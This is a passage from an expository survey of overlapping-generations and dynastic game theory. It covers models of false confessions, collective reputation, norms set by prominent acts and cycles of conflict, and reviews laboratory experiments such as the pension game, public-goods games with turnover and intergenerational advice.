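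Anderlini and colleagues use sequential equilibrium, a solution concept that allows such beliefs if they follow from a shared account of how people make mistakes, with those mistakes becoming vanishingly rare. Suppose leaders falsely confess to an offence by their own country once in 1,000 times, but mistakenly refuse to fight only once in a million. A confession is then about 1,000 times more likely to be false than true. Leaders almost never accuse the other country falsely, so their successors believe those accusations. Anderlini and colleagues compare this pattern to a population that struggles to accept blame for its part in a long conflict.

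Physical evidence may not correct the error. In the model, each period leaves a public trace that may be misleading. Suppose the trace is right 91 per cent of the time and is otherwise equally likely to indicate any of the eight other combinations of actions. Evidence that France refused to fight is then about 81 times as likely if it did refuse as if both countries fought. This reduces the odds that the confession is false from 1,000 to 1 to about 12 to 1, so the successor still dismisses the confession. If false confessions happened one time in 100 and mistaken refusals one time in 10,000, the same evidence would bring the odds to nearly even. Leaders can safely ignore the evidence only when mistakes are extremely rare compared with errors in the evidence, and real societies may not meet that condition.

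### How poorer information can improve memory

If the evidence is perfect, the cycle of frequent war is impossible, because a French leader can work out from the record what the previous German leader knew, and so what message that leader sent. A private message from the French predecessor adds nothing. The game therefore works as if there were no messages, and neither country can average less than −8.

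Giving leaders less information about the present has the same effect. In the original model, leaders see exactly what the other country does, while their successors see only imperfect evidence of it. The leaders therefore know something they can't prove, and their successors have to decide whether to believe them.

Now suppose that leaders, even while in office, cannot see the other country's action directly and see only the same imperfect evidence that their successors will see. A predecessor then knows nothing about the other country's behaviour that the successor can't learn from the public record. Anderlini and colleagues prove that every equilibrium without randomisation then gives the same payoffs, after any history, as one in which leaders ignore messages. In that equivalent equilibrium, both countries may be unsure what happened, but they correctly judge how likely each possible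 past is, given the evidence.

Poorer information therefore rules out the cycle of near-constant war, but it doesn't ensure cooperation, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium. If leaders see present actions imperfectly but more accurately than their successors will, messages can still matter. Anderlini and colleagues leave open whether payoffs can fall below −8 in this case.

### When a successor believes a warning

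All equilibria with payoffs below the minmax level require a particular kind of disagreement between generations. In their paper on the super folk theorem, Anderlini and colleagues define "Inter-Generational Agreement" by two conditions. A member's belief about what the other dynasties have heard must not change after the member sees how the others act, and the member's belief about the messages the others are now sending must match what the successor will believe. If both conditions hold after every history, the dynasties can reach only payoffs that permanent players could also reach.

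The French leaders violate these conditions. A leader who has seen Germany defect in peacetime knows that Germany is punishing France, but the successor is certain that it isn't. Anderlini and colleagues regard the choice between accepting and excluding such beliefs as largely a matter of intuition. A single leader might well dismiss a predecessor's warning, but it is harder to accept that an endless line of leaders would do so. Those who serve in peacetime during a punishment discover that the warning was true, and then fail to convince their successors.

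However, fully honest communication needs unusual beliefs too. If a newcomer hears that earlier players committed 1,000 offences, the simplest explanation may be that the predecessor made one mistake in describing the past. For honest messages to work after every history, the newcomer must instead believe that all 1,000 offences happened. The newcomer must therefore consider a single false message less likely than any number of mistaken actions combined, an assumption that Anderlini and colleagues call far from natural in their paper on social memory.

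The problem persists when leaders serve longer. Leaders who serve for up to L periods can treat the game as L separate games, played in turn, and act at most once in each. Any equilibrium with one-period leaders and discount factor δ then has a counterpart with longer-serving leaders and discount factor δ^(1/L), even if leaders enter and leave at different dates. For example, an equilibrium at δ = 0.95 with one-period leaders has a counterpart at about 0.997 when leaders serve for up to 20 periods.

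False memories can help cooperation. If dynasties can hold each other below the minmax level, they can punish each other more harshly than permanent players can. Anderlini and colleagues give examples in which two countries with poor evidence about the past sustain cooperation at a lower δ than permanent players would need. They don't know whether this advantage holds in general. The cycle of frequent war can't simply serve as the threat, because it is an equilibrium only when δ is high.

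## How norms persist and reverse across generations

The folk theorems allow many patterns of behaviour but don't show which one a community will follow, or for how long. If good and bad equilibria differed only in what people expect, a community could switch from one to the other immediately. In three models, present behaviour depends on what earlier members did, so the community may not switch that quickly.

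### A bad name that newcomers inherit

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993; journal version 1996) considers workers who meet a new employer each period. The employer can offer a responsible job or a routine one. Both sides gain from the responsible job if the worker is honest, but a worker who cheats does more damage there than in the routine job. Some workers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists, who weigh the gain from cheating against the harm to their reputation.

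Employers only sometimes discover that a worker has cheated before, and they can't tell how long a worker has belonged to the group. They therefore judge a worker with an apparently clean record partly by how the rest of the group has behaved.

Suppose 30 per cent of workers are honest, 10 per cent are dishonest and 60 per cent are opportunists. Each worker stays for another period with probability 0.9, and a newcomer replaces anyone who leaves. Employers discover past cheating half the time, and they offer the responsible job only if they are at least 80 per cent sure that a worker will be honest. That job is worth 4 more to a worker than the routine one. A worker gains 1 per period by cheating in either job, and workers discount the future by 5 per cent a period.

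If opportunists behave honestly, an employer can be 94 per cent sure that someone with a clean record will be honest, and offers them the responsible job. Cheating throughout a career would then gain an opportunist 6.9 but lose them 11.8 in expected access to responsible jobs, so opportunists stay honest. If they all cheat, an employer can be only 44 per cent sure that someone with a clean record will be honest. Nobody is then offered the responsible job, so opportunists have no reason to protect their records.

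Now suppose the group starts out honest, but for one period bribes are so large that every opportunist takes them. Bribes return to normal the next period. The opportunists who cheated already risk discovery, and in this example cheating again doesn't increase that risk, so they keep cheating.

Newcomers have clean records, but employers can't distinguish them from other workers. In the first period after the shock, an employer could be only 53 per cent sure that a worker had a clean record, even if every opportunist who entered after the shock behaved honestly. This figure would not reach 80 per cent until the tenth period, when enough of the older workers had left. For a newcomer in the first period, the future responsible jobs that honesty might bring are worth only 3.4 today, while cheating is still worth 6.9, so the newcomer cheats. The next newcomers face elders who have all cheated,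 so they cheat too, and corruption continues long after everyone present at the shock has gone.

The newcomer cheats even under the most optimistic assumption about how other newcomers will behave, so corruption is the only equilibrium after the shock. In grim trigger, by contrast, newcomers punish an old offence only because they expect others to do so.

Tirole shows by the same reasoning that a one-period crackdown can fail. Opportunists who enter during a crackdown keep clean records because they have no chance to profit from cheating. In the example, they will stay honest after it ends only if employers will start trusting clean records within four periods. Trust can't return before the tenth period, so the crackdown must last at least five periods to undo the effects of one bad period. Even then, people must expect one another to remain honest. Tirole found this asymmetry in an example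 and did not prove that corruption generally rises faster than it falls.

The trap requires slow turnover, because otherwise the tainted generation would leave before newcomers gave up on honesty. It also requires that employers not know when each person joined. A firm with a reputation for poor quality faces a similar problem, since customers know the average quality of its products but not who made each one. If the firm dismisses only the workers it has caught, it may never recover. Its only chance could then be to dismiss everyone, including the honest workers, if it can afford to.

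Reputation can also support corruption directly. In another version of Tirole's model, officials who provide a service without a bribe risk becoming known as people who give in. If firms usually pay, even an official who would rather do the job may refuse to do it without a bribe, so that firms keep paying later.

### Expectations that rest on a remembered event

In Tirole's model, the older members really are less trustworthy after the shock. Acemoglu and Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, show how an event can still matter after everyone who took part in it has left. In their model, each generation is one person, who deals first with the predecessor and then with the successor, and makes a single choice that applies to both.

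The game is a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cooperators get 1 each, a lone cooperator loses 2, and anyone who doesn't cooperate gets 0. Each person deals with a predecessor and a successor. People who give the two dealings equal weight cooperate when the average of the two partners' chances of cooperating is at least 67 per cent.

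In one model, 5 per cent of people always cooperate and 5 per cent never do, whatever they expect. The rest get imperfect information about what their predecessor chose. Occasionally a person is prominent, and all later generations know what that person chose.

Suppose news about ordinary people is right 80 per cent of the time, and the last prominent person cooperated. Everyone since has followed that example except the 5 per cent who never cooperate. A person deciding whether to cooperate would therefore put the chance that their predecessor cooperated at 95 per cent, but bad news about the predecessor lowers it to 83 per cent. The chance that their successor will cooperate is still 95 per cent. The average of the two is 89 per cent, which is high enough for the person to cooperate despite the bad news.

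If the last prominent person did not cooperate, good news about the predecessor raises the probability that the predecessor cooperated only from 0.05 to 0.17. Even if the successor would cooperate with probability 0.95, the average is 0.56, which is too low to make cooperation worthwhile. People therefore treat bad news as an error under a norm of cooperation and good news as an error under a norm of non-cooperation. The payoffs and the quality of the news are the same in both cases, and only the prominent person's public act, which may have happened many generations ago, differs.

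Acemoglu and Jackson focus on the most cooperative equilibrium. In the example, general distrust could also follow a prominent act of cooperation, if people expected distrust. But after a prominent refusal to cooperate, no equilibrium is more cooperative than general distrust until another prominent person appears.

More accurate news makes both norms less durable. If news is right 98 per cent of the time, bad news after a prominent act of cooperation leaves a 28 per cent chance that the predecessor cooperated. The average is then at most 61 per cent, so people who receive bad news stop cooperating. Their successors must allow for this as well as for people who never cooperate, and doubt grows with each generation. The table shows the percentage chance that an ordinary person cooperates if no other prominent person appears.

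| Generations since the prominent act | After cooperation | After refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5 |
| 2 | 89 | 11 |
| 3 | 84 | 16 |
| 10 | 62 | 38 |
| Very many | 50 | 50 |

Acemoglu and Jackson prove that when a norm drifts, it always drifts away from the last prominent choice. In their full model, people also worry increasingly that their successor will misinterpret their cooperation. Norms last longer when generations are large, because people learn less about everyone else from news about one person.

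A prominent person can break a bad norm without waiting for this drift. If news is again right 80 per cent of the time, but a lone cooperator loses 1.2 instead of 2, people need an average of only 55 per cent to cooperate. An ordinary person who hears good news about the predecessor still won't cooperate, because the average would be 47 per cent even if the successor responded to good news. A prominent person who hears the same news knows that the successor and later generations will see the choice clearly. This raises the average to 56 per cent, just enough for the prominent person to cooperate and start a new norm. It would not be enough if the loss were 2, so visibility helps only if the risk of going first is moderate.

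The next generation is more willing to follow a prominent choice because later generations will also see it and so have more reason to coordinate on it. Bhaskar's result about short memories does not apply here because everyone knows the last prominent choice, however old it is.

Acemoglu and Jackson's leading illustration is Nelson Mandela, who presented the 1995 Rugby World Cup trophy to South Africa's team while wearing its jersey, long a symbol of apartheid. The example fits the model, but it can't isolate the gesture's effect from the effects of the new constitution and the country's other changes at the time.

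### When hostility stops being informative

In the previous section, dynasties of leaders could return to war because successors dismissed true warnings. In *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), conflict recurs even though everyone reasons correctly from what they know.

Two groups take turns. In each period, a new representative of one group responds to the other group's last move and then makes a move towards that group's next representative. A normal group wants peace if the other side is peaceful, but a group may instead be bad and always hostile. Representatives sometimes mistake a peaceful move for a hostile one, but never the reverse. They know which period it is but see only the latest move, so they can't tell how a conflict began.

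Suppose mutual peace is worth 1 and mutual hostility 0, and a side that is peaceful while the other is hostile gets −1. Each group has a 20 per cent chance of being bad, and people misread 5 per cent of peaceful moves. A peaceful move is then worthwhile if the other group has at most a 47 per cent chance of being bad. Since 20 per cent is below this threshold, the first representative begins peacefully.

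If the representative in period 1 sees hostility, either the other group is bad, which has probability 0.2, or it is normal and was misread, which has probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The chance that it is bad is therefore 0.2/0.24, or 83 per cent, so the representative is hostile in return.

The next representative sees this hostility without knowing that it is retaliation. But by then somebody could have misread either of two earlier moves, so hostility is weaker evidence that the other side is bad. The evidence weakens further as the number of earlier moves grows.

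| Period in which a representative sees hostility | Chance that the other group is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 6 | 49% |
| 7 | 45% |

In period 7, the chance falls below 47 per cent, and the representative makes a peaceful move. If the other group is normal and reads the move correctly, peace returns. The count then starts again, because a bad group would not have made a peaceful move in period 7, so hostility just afterwards is strong evidence that the group is bad. Conflicts start at random times but can end only at scheduled ones, so misreading the first move leads to six hostile moves in a row, while misreading the sixth leads to only one.

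Making misunderstandings rarer doesn't eliminate conflict. If people misread 1 per cent of peaceful moves instead of 5 per cent, the cycle lengthens from 7 periods to 30, because an apparently hostile act is stronger evidence of hostility when mistakes are unusual. Even as misreadings approach zero, two normal groups in this example spend about 13 per cent of the time in conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this share disappears only if the groups also start with almost no reason to suspect each other.

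The schedule is fixed because representatives know the date. If they don't know it, they can't all respond to hostility with hostility, because conflict would then become almost universal and reveal nothing about the other side. In equilibrium, a representative who sees hostility randomises, and in the example tries peace about 14 per cent of the time. Cycles also persist if representatives see any fixed number of past moves, though attempts at peace no longer come at regular intervals. But if a group learned that the other side had misread its peaceful move, it would end the conflict at once, because it would know that the hostility was only a response.

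Some evidence supports the first half of this mechanism. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a study by DellaVigna and colleagues, who found that Croatians who received nationalist radio from Serbia were more nationalistic and more supportive of action against Serbs. It is harder to show that conflicts end because hostility has become uninformative. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties ended a civil war with a power-sharing agreement in 1957. According to the account they quote, the leaders reached the agreement because they were horrified by the violence and had learned from earlier failed negotiations. Learning the value of compromise in this way is different from concluding that the other side may never have been aggressive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that their explanation still needs serious empirical work.

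### Reassurance in private and in public

Talking might prevent conflicts that begin with a misunderstanding. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) adds messages to a model of this kind. Each meeting is between an old member of one group and a young member of the other. The old member imperfectly remembers how the other group behaved last time, and can give up some payoff to send a reassuring message before both choose their actions.

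Sending reassurance has to require a moderate sacrifice. If the sacrifice is too small, bad groups send reassurance as well and nobody believes it, and if it is too large, nobody sends it. When the sacrifice is moderate, normal members sometimes send reassurance after an alarming experience and never after a good one. Bad groups imitate them just often enough to keep the listener undecided between peace and conflict.

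Private reassurance makes conflict between normal groups less likely to begin but doesn't shorten it. A conflict in this model ends only when somebody mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If this happens 5 per cent of the time, conflicts last 20 periods on average. This finding may not carry over to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main model, where representatives, unlike Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's members, use the date to judge how much a hostile act reveals.

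The outcome changes if a message and its result may leak to the public, because later members can then coordinate on them, much as Acemoglu and Jackson's generations coordinate on a prominent act. A publicly known success can lead to permanent peace, and a publicly known failure can lead to permanent distrust. For some payoffs, both equilibria exist no matter how unlikely leaks are. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore favour private channels unless the public is ready to forgive after one successful reconciliation.

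### Why remedies differ

Bad behaviour persists for a different reason in each of the three main models, so better information has different effects. In Tirole's model, newcomers suffer because employers confuse them with their elders, and a reliable record of when each person joined would protect them. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, each generation follows a shared memory. More accurate information about individuals makes people rely on that memory less, but this weakens good norms as well as bad ones. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the groups don't know who started the conflict.

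If an amnesty erased every record of past cheating in Tirole's example, opportunists would again have clean records to protect. The dishonest 10 per cent would get clean records too, but an employer who expected opportunists to behave well could still be 90 per cent sure of any worker, so trust could return immediately instead of after ten periods. Acemoglu and Jackson argue in an article for VoxEU that a public amnesty works only if people widely understand and believe it, because it has to change what they expect of each other. An amnesty would do less for the two groups in conflict, because their representatives are hostile out of fear of what the other side will do next, and forgiving the other side's past acts wouldn't show whether it is bad.

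People who expect another amnesty also have less reason to behave well now. In Li and Lukyanov's model, young members who defect against a cooperator acquire a stigma. If the stigma might disappear before the next match, defection becomes more attractive, and cooperation falls in any stable equilibrium where some strategic members cooperate and others don't. If the stigma always disappears, every strategic young member defects. An amnesty can therefore clear a group's inherited bad reputation, but only if members believe there won't be another.

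## Experiments in which players enter and leave

Models of reputation, memory and punishment assume that people work out how later members will respond to what they do now. A few experimenters have tested this assumption by having subjects enter a game at different times and leave it for good.

### The pension game with real players

Offerman and colleagues ran the pension game with 77 students at Tilburg University. The payoffs were the usual 50, 15, 70 and 30, in Dutch guilders. After each choice there was a 90 per cent chance that another player would follow. The last player in a line received 40 guilders regardless of their choice. If everyone uses grim trigger, a player can expect 49 guilders from giving and 31 from keeping, so universal giving is an equilibrium by a wide margin.

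Each student first wrote down a strategy that had to cover every place in the line and every possible history. The students then played the game, and each one whose turn came made a single choice after seeing all the earlier choices. A die roll determined whether they were paid according to their strategies or their choices. Of the 77 students, 39 received only the rules. The other 38 also read a recommendation to use grim trigger, with a short explanation of why following it would be in their interest if everyone else did the same. The instructions attributed this advice to a participant in an earlier session so that it would not look like a hint from the experimenters.

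Students who had only the rules gave in 5 of 31 choices, or 16.1 per cent. With the recommendation, students gave in 11 of 30, or 36.7 per cent. They gave more often after a gift (60 per cent of the time) than after a refusal (29 per cent), but the difference was too small to make giving worthwhile. Players who gave earned 36 guilders on average, and those who kept earned 42.5. With a 29 per cent rate of giving after refusals, giving would have been the better choice only if the rate after gifts had been above 76 per cent.

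The written strategies show why so few players gave.

| Written strategy | Rules only | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 28 | 16 |
| Always give | 5 | 2 |
| Grim trigger, as recommended | – | 8 |
| Another trigger-like strategy | 2 | 12 |
| Other | 4 | 0 |

Only two of the 39 students without the recommendation came up with something like a trigger strategy, compared with 20 of the 38 who received it. Most of those 20 devised their own instead of copying the advice. Of the students' own 14 strategies across the two groups, 13 were more forgiving than grim trigger, and most of these resembled tit-for-tat. Ten of the 14 were also more cautious, in that they had the first player with a choice keep.

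These counts come from the 1998 working paper. In the abstract of the 2001 published version, Offerman and colleagues write that most subjects used "safe history-independent strategies" even after the recommendation. By the earlier count, 18 of 38 did, just under half. Reclassifying two students would reverse the majority, so the two versions differ little.

### Why the trigger strategies unravelled

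Offerman and colleagues then simulated all the students in a treatment playing their written strategies in a single line, a million times in random order. Without the recommendation, about 18 per cent of players gave at every place in the line. With it, 37 per cent of the first players gave, but the figure soon fell to 7 per cent. Many students stopped keeping unconditionally because of the recommendation, but later players received less support than they did without it.

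A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose 42 per cent of players always keep, as in the recommendation treatment, and all the others use grim trigger. The first player with a choice gives with a probability of 58 per cent. One refusal stops every later grim-trigger player from giving, so the second player gives only if neither of the first two always keeps, which has a probability of 0.58², or 34 per cent. By the fifth player, the probability of giving has fallen to 7 per cent.

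More forgiving strategies would not have helped much. When Offerman and colleagues replaced the recommended strategy with tit-for-tat in the simulation, giving still fell to 9 per cent. A tit-for-tat player copies a refusal, and the next player may copy it again. Giving averaged 23 per cent under the defector-detector rule, which has players punish a refusal but not a justified punishment. Refusals spread less easily under this rule, but the unconditional keepers still produced new ones.

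No student would have gained by being the only one to adopt a better rule. In the simulation with the defector-detector rule, players who followed the rule averaged 34.4 guilders, while those who always kept averaged 36.0. The rule-followers' earnings also varied more. A student who suspected that too few others would reciprocate was right to keep.

Some students also seem to have disliked the threat itself. Five who had written down grim trigger as their strategy gave when their turn came, although the strategy required them to keep. Offerman and colleagues think these students may have noticed how harsh the strategy was only when they had to carry it out.

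The experiment is small, with four lines of players in each treatment. Players in a line react to one another, so each line counts as one observation. The difference between 16.1 and 36.7 per cent has a p-value of 0.06. The lowest p-value a two-sided rank test on eight lines can give is about 0.03, and that would require every line with the recommendation to be more cooperative than every line without it. The evidence from the written strategies is stronger, because students wrote them independently.

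Helland, Hovi and Monkerud (2012), in *Can exit prizes induce lame ducks to shirk less?*, also point out that the number of students in the laboratory put a known upper limit on the length of the line, so the game could not go on indefinitely. Strictly speaking, backward induction then rules out giving. This probably does not explain the results, since 33 of the 39 students without a recommendation wrote strategies that ignored earlier choices.

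### Giving when everyone knows the end

People sometimes give even when selfish players have no reason to. Van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1998), in *Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment*, used a similar game whose last period everyone knew in advance, so by backward induction giving is not an equilibrium. An earlier discussion paper on these experiments, *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995), nevertheless reports fairly high transfers, even among experienced players.

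The experimenters also varied what later generations could see of earlier transfers. This hardly changed how much people gave, although they should have given less when nobody could find out if they were giving for fear of punishment. There were only weak signs that subjects rewarded generous predecessors. Helland and colleagues likewise summarise the 1998 results as showing that knowing the history explained neither how much people gave nor how much their gifts varied.

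Van der Heijden and colleagues' subjects may have cooperated more than Offerman and colleagues' students because they played repeatedly, which can give people reasons to cooperate other than generosity. The students had only one turn, so the comparison does not show that people are generally more generous than they were. The payoffs do not account for the difference. A standard index of how far a game favours cooperation, the gain from mutual cooperation divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs, is (50 − 30)/(70 − 15) = 0.36 in the pension game and 0.39 in van der Heijden and colleagues' game. Learning does not explain the difference either, since Offerman and colleagues note that cooperation in the earlier game did not rise as subjects gained experience.

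In Samuelson's economy, people depend on transfers because they cannot store anything for old age. In *Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings* (1997), van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues let subjects save as well as give, and the subjects gradually opted out of the transfers.

Güth, Offerman and colleagues, in *Are Family Transfers Crowded Out by Public Transfers?*, had several families play side by side. Subjects could support the old in their own family or give grants to children, and a compulsory pension system moved money between families. When the compulsory transfers were larger, subjects cut back on grants relative to support for the old. This result resembles Rangel's warning that guaranteed pensions can reduce spending on later generations, but the reason may be different, because a grant to a child in this experiment partly benefited other families through the pension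 system.

### Replacing one member every three periods

In most public-goods experiments, subjects contribute generously at first and then less and less. These experiments normally keep the same people together throughout. Duffy and Lafky (2015), in *Birth, death and public good provision*, asked whether contributions also decline in a group whose members come and go.

The experiment involved 152 students in Pittsburgh and 16 groups of four. In each period, every member had 100 tokens. A token was worth 10 cents to its owner if kept, or 4 cents to each of the four members if contributed. Members would get $16 each if everyone contributed everything, and $10 each if nobody contributed. But contributing a token always cost its owner 6 cents, so selfish players would contribute nothing.

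Eight of the groups had fixed membership and played for 12 periods. The other eight played for 36 periods, and one member left every three periods. Most members of these groups stayed for 12 periods, but some at the beginning and end had shorter stays. Newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier contributions. The table shows average contributions as a share of the tokens available.

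| | Fixed groups | Changing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 49% | 44% |
| Period 12 | 5% | 26% |
| Period 27 | – | 21% |
| Period 36 | – | 11% |
| Members in their twelfth and last period | 5% | 16% |

Contributions fell in both kinds of group, but much more slowly where membership changed, partly because new people kept arriving. Newcomers expected the group to contribute about half of its tokens, whether they entered early or late, and their own first contributions were as large near the end of the session as at the start.

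Contributions also fell faster with experience in fixed groups, by about 2.9 percentage points for each period a member had played, compared with 1.5 points in changing groups. In their last period, members of changing groups contributed more than three times as much as members of fixed groups. If contributions fell only because individuals learned that they earn more by contributing nothing, members with the same experience should have contributed about the same in both treatments.

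Duffy and Lafky favour the explanation that people match what they have seen others do. In a fixed group, members see each other's contributions fall and cut their own. In a changing group, a newcomer who hasn't seen this decline contributes a lot, and the others respond by contributing more in later periods. Members did contribute more after periods in which the rest of their group had been generous, but not in the period when a newcomer arrived. This suggests that they were responding to the newcomer's contributions rather than to the feeling of a fresh start.

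A player's last period also differs between the treatments. In a fixed group, everybody reaches it together, so a member who would match the others' contributions expects them to contribute nothing. In a changing group, a departing member plays with three people who will stay. The ordinary laboratory "end-game effect" may therefore be partly a response to other people reaching their last period. But Duffy and Lafky changed the supply of newcomers and the timing of exits together, so their results don't separate the two effects. In period 36, when all four remaining members left together, contributions were 11 per cent, not significantly different from the 5 per cent at the end of the fixed groups.

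Averaged over all periods, contributions were 26 per cent in changing groups and 23 per cent in fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averages also varied widely between groups with the same rules, ranging from 10 to 50 per cent among the changing groups. The experiment does support slower decay over a session three times as long.

Newcomers sometimes contribute less than established members. Otten, Frey and colleagues (2022), in *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game*, analysed about 1.5 million contributions by 135,000 people in an online game. Cooperation was lower where group membership changed, apparently because newcomers contributed less at first. They contributed more as they settled in. With so many players, sampling error is a minor concern, but the changes were not randomly assigned, and people may be more likely to leave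 a group that is already doing badly.

*Cooperation in changing groups* (Otten, 2023) reports on laboratory and field experiments as well as the online game. Newcomers at first contributed differently from existing members, then largely conformed. Groups punished newcomers more than existing members for breaking norms, and newcomers had less influence on how the group provided its public goods. Grund, Harbring and Thommes also found, in the laboratory experiment in *Public Good Provision in Blended Groups of Partners and Strangers*, that teams were less productive when some members kept switching groups. So Duffy and Lafky's result probably depends on newcomers who arrive optimistic and know nothing of the group's past.

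### Prizes for members who are about to leave

Retiring legislators offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. According to Helland and colleagues, most studies of the United States Congress find that members attend somewhat less in their final period, but few find that they vote differently. Scholars often explain the voting result by selection, since voters tend to elect people who share their views and would vote the same way without the threat of losing their seats. The results also depend on how researchers define the start of the final period.

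Helland and colleagues tested in the laboratory whether a party could keep departing members working by promising them a reward. Three players at a time decided whether to contribute to a public good, and one player left after every period. Three of the five students in each group stayed for three periods, while the two who began as older players stayed for only one or two. Contributing took 100 from a player and gave 60 to each of the three. In half of the groups, the two players who were staying could then vote to give the departing player a prize of 50, which they did not have to pay for. If the other two contributed, a departing player got 230 by contributing and winning the prize, or 220 by contributing nothing and getting no prize.

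Helland and colleagues replaced the final newcomers with computer programs to avoid an obvious last round. One program joined in the fourth period and another in the fifth, and the subjects knew that both used grim trigger. A student who entered in the third period could therefore still expect successors to respond to earlier play.

The experiment involved 80 students at a Norwegian business school, in 16 groups of five. Departing players contributed 75 per cent of the time when prizes were available and 15 per cent of the time when they weren't, a difference that is statistically clear even with eight groups in each condition. Players with more periods ahead of them contributed 70 per cent of the time with prizes and 46 per cent without, but that gap could be due to chance.

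The prize therefore worked, but Helland and colleagues doubt that the theory explains why. Under grim trigger, once anybody has failed to contribute, nobody should contribute again or vote for a prize. After such a failure, departing players in the prize groups still contributed 57 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent in the other groups. The remaining players also kept awarding prizes, and in the first three periods 75 per cent of their votes after a failure were in favour. A departing player could expect to win the prize regardless of the group's history, so the threat of losing it was weak.

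One alternative is gift exchange, in which a departing player does the group a favour and the others return it. Another is that players may have voted for the prize because it gave somebody 50 at no cost to themselves. But they voted for it 80 per cent of the time when the departing player had contributed and 63 per cent when the player had not. The comparison involves too few groups to show whether players were rewarding the contribution.

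Helland and colleagues find most support for a third explanation, that the prize drew people's attention to cooperation. In the last two periods, a program was certain to vote against the prize if cooperation had already failed. Even then, departing players in the prize groups contributed 42 per cent of the time, while those in the other groups never did. However, the 42 per cent comes from six groups, one of which had cooperated until the fourth period. Without that group, the average is 30 per cent. Some students may also not have worked out that the program would vote no.

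The experiment is an easy test because the prize takes nothing from the other players. In the overlapping-generations prisoner's dilemma, a younger player must accept a payoff of 0 so that a departing partner can get 3. Helland and colleagues argue that parties can often reward retiring politicians while giving up little, for example with an ambassador's post, but a firm must pay a bonus out of its own funds.

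Departing members can do more harm when they can pass costs on to those who remain. In the experiment in *Understanding the Emergence of Public Debt*, subjects voted on how much to borrow for public goods, and taxes later repaid the debt. A single generation borrowed prudently. When several generations followed one another, debt rose quickly as soon as voters could leave it to their successors, and debt ceilings did not solve the problem. With overlapping generations, borrowing rose and fell with the age of the majority of voters, much as the theory of voting on pensions suggests.

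### Does overlap itself help?

Xu and Potters (2018) ran the closest later test of Cremer's theory in *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*. They compared two-member organizations that replace one member per period (staggered replacement) with organizations that replace both members at the same time. If overlap gives short-lived members a reason to cooperate, members should cooperate more in the staggered organizations. Xu and Potters found "at best weak support" for this. Newcomers to the staggered organizations responded to the organization's history, as the cooperative equilibrium requires, but not enough to raise cooperation substantially.

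The experiments differ in whether selfish players could have sustained cooperation at all, and in whether newcomers had the information they would need.

| Experiment | Is cooperation an equilibrium? | Do newcomers know the past? |
|---|---|---|
| Offerman and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Van der Heijden and colleagues (1998) | No | In some treatments |
| Duffy and Lafky | No | No |
| Helland and colleagues | Yes, but departing players need a prize | Yes |
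| Xu and Potters | Yes, with staggered replacement | Yes |

Only three of these experiments can test the equilibrium reasoning. In each, the past influenced what people did, but less than the equilibrium requires. Van der Heijden and colleagues, and Duffy and Lafky, found cooperation where selfish players would not cooperate at all, so it must have had another source, such as generosity, a habit of matching others or a misunderstanding of what was in one's own interest. These influences can also interfere with the equilibrium, because a player who rewards a departing colleague out of kindness weakens the threat that is supposed to keep everyone cooperating.

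The results of the pension game do not show whether people would do better if they understood one another's intentions. Offerman and colleagues doubted that playing the game many times was the right approach, since people who find out in old age how their children will treat them have no second chance. They suggested letting successive generations talk to each other instead.

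## Experiments in which players advise their successors

In *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Intergenerational Games*, Schotter and Sopher (2003) let players leave advice for their successors. One group plays a game and leaves, and a new group then plays the same game in the same roles. Each player earns their own payoff from the game plus half of their successor's, so they have a reason to write useful advice. Schotter and Sopher compare the players to a chief executive whose pay depends partly on how the firm does after retirement.

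The generations in these experiments do not overlap. Everyone in a group leaves at the same time, and nobody plays with a member of another generation, so younger colleagues can't give a departing player a final reward or withhold one. The design therefore tests how behaviour passes from one generation to the next, not what keeps members cooperating when they are about to leave. Schotter's (2023) book about these games discusses overlapping-generations games and games between dynasties as separate types.

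### Advice in a coordination game

The players in the 2003 study play a "battle of the sexes" game, in which each chooses 1 or 2 and they earn something only if their choices match.

| | Column player chooses 1 | Column player chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses 1** | 150, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Row player chooses 2** | 0, 0 | 50, 150 |

The payoffs are in francs, with 50 francs worth $2. Both players want to match, but the row player prefers that both choose 1 and the column player prefers that both choose 2. Either outcome is an equilibrium even without any threat of punishment.

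The working paper version, Schotter and Sopher (2000), *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games*, gives detailed results. Each pair played once. Players then suggested a choice to their own successor and could add a written explanation, which the successor's opponent didn't see. In the main treatment, which ran for 81 generations, players received this advice and could also look through all earlier play. Schotter and Sopher branched two more lines off this one after generation 52. In one, players received advice but saw only the previous generation's play; in the other, they saw the full history but received no advice.

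| Information | Generations | Pairs that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and full history | 81 | 58% |
| Advice and the previous generation's play | About 80 | 49% |
| Full history without advice | 66 | 29% |

In the game's mixed equilibrium, each player chooses their own favourite with probability 3/4, and the pair matches 37.5 per cent of the time. Players with a complete record but no advice matched no more often than this.

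Schotter and Sopher conclude that players do best with both advice and history, but the evidence that history adds anything to advice is weak. The main treatment's 58 per cent match rate includes a successful period long before the lines separated. From generation 46 onward, its pairs matched in only 16 of 36 generations, or 44 per cent. Each treatment also consists of a single line of players, so one early accident could have affected many later generations.

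### How conventions formed and broke

In the first 24 generations of the main treatment, pairs chose the column player's favourite outcome 17 times, including nine times in a row. In the next 21 generations, they chose it only once and the row player's favourite 11 times. Most pairs in the following 21 generations failed to match, but pairs in the last 15 chose the column player's favourite 10 times.

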